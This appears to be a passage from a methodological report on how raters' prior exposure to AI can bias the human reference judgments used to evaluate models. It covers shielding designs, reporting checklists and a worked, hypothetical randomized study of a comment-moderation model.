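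Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that shielding can be the ethical choice, because without it the score may become unreliable for everyone. They accept that shielding is impossible where it would be unacceptable for even one person to go without the score. The stakes are usually lower in labelling. A company that moderates online comments could permanently turn off AI suggestions for a random 5% of its moderators and lose only some speed. Their labels would serve as reference judgments that the tool had not anchored.

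Carry-over can still affect judgments about shielded patients, because a doctor who uses the score for most patients may learn what it responds to and apply the same reasoning to them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do not consider this serious if the change lasts, because it then becomes part of ordinary practice, which the updated score should reflect. But reference judgments are meant to be free of the score's influence, so even a lasting change defeats the purpose of shielding.

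Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some doctors only to shielded patients. An evaluator similarly needs a separate group of moderators who never see the tool's suggestions and preferably don't sit beside colleagues who do. These moderators must stay in the group for years, whereas a hospital can shield different patients each time. The design protects only against the influence of the company's own tool, because moderators can still use a chatbot at home.

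### What to report

Whichever design an evaluator chooses, readers need enough detail to judge how independent the people were. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* what developers should report when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Most of their section on human baselines also applies to judgments. They prefer human performance to other models' scores partly because it is "a more static comparison point". It is more static than the scores of models that improve every few months, but people's judgments can also change, and the standard's items on human baselines do not cover participants' earlier AI use.

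*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) comes closer, with 33 guidelines for experiments on how AI affects people, though nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. They include recording participants' earlier use of AI tools, AI literacy and attitudes before random assignment, since the experiment can change answers collected later. Baltay and colleagues list as a limitation that, in half their design, they measured personality only after students had worked with the AI.

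Drawing on both documents, a report on human reference judgments should state:

- how many people took part, their qualifications, and how the evaluator recruited them, including anything likely to bias the sample
- the dates of the judgments
- the instructions, the time allowed and actually spent, the pay, and any tools or websites people could use
- whether anyone supervised the work, and how the evaluator checked that people followed rules on AI use
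- how many people refused, dropped out or were excluded, in each group and for what reasons
- agreement among the people themselves, and a margin of error for every score
- any difference between what the people and the model saw or had to do

The evaluator should also record each rater's exposure history. A short questionnaire can ask which AI models the person uses, how often, since when and for what. It should also ask whether they have used the model under test or rated its outputs before, and whether they have asked any chatbot about the kind of question in the study. The answers allow only rough comparisons, because people forget and may not notice AI in search results, but without them nobody can later check whether agreement with the model rises with exposure.

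### A worked plan

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model can replace people in judging whether online comments are insulting. The developer has a private archive of 300 comments that people labelled in 2021, and adds 300 comments from this year. Before collecting any new data, the developer requires the model to agree with at least 75% of people's judgments, including those of people the model has had little chance to influence. The developer freezes the model for the whole study.

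1. The developer recruits 400 regular chatbot users and 200 people who have hardly ever used one. Everyone fills in the exposure questionnaire and gives their age, education and income.
2. It explains to the regular users that they may have to go without AI for two weeks, and pays them all equally and well. Only those who accept enter the random draw, which gives 200 of them 14 days without AI and the other 200 a single day.
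3. Everyone then judges 30 comments in a supervised session, 15 old and 15 new, using the 2021 instructions. They see no AI output. A few extra comments with obvious answers show whether any group has become careless.
4. After all the answers are locked in, some raters see the model's verdicts and may revise their own. This measures anchoring, and the revised answers stay out of the reference data.
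5. The developer reweights the non-users to match the population. It keeps the regular users in the groups to which it assigned them, even if some broke the rules, and reports how many dropped out of each.

Each group provides 6,000 judgments, or ten per comment. If agreement with the model varies between raters with a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two groups of 200 has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The study can therefore detect a four-point effect fairly reliably but will usually miss a one-point effect. The results might look like this:

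| Source of judgments | Model's agreement, old comments | Model's agreement, new comments |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 archive | 71% | – |
| Non-users, reweighted | 74% | 73% |
| Regular users after 14 days without AI | 76% | 75% |
| Regular users after one day without AI | 79% | 78% |

The three-point difference between the two groups of regular users is the best evidence that AI influenced their judgments, because they were randomly assigned to go without AI for a shorter or longer time. This evidence holds only if dropout was low and similar in both groups, and if their answers on the obvious comments show that both groups took equal care. The difference probably understates the full effect, since much of the influence from earlier AI use would last more than two weeks.

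The five-point gap between non-users and regular users after one day could partly reflect differences that existed before anyone used a chatbot. The three-point gap between the archive and today's non-users could come from changing views, different raters or second-hand influence.

On the old comments, the model passes the 75% threshold with both groups of regular users but fails with the archive and the non-users. By its own rule, the developer should not yet replace its human raters. It could identify the comments on which the groups differ most and keep human raters for those. If it plans to repeat the evaluation every year, it could also start hiding the model's suggestions from a few newly hired moderators now, before they get used to seeing them.

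A smaller team could leave out the non-users and the two-week break but keep the archive, the supervised sessions and the exposure questionnaire. It would still see the gap between 71% and 79% on the old comments but would have no randomized evidence of how much of that gap came from AI.
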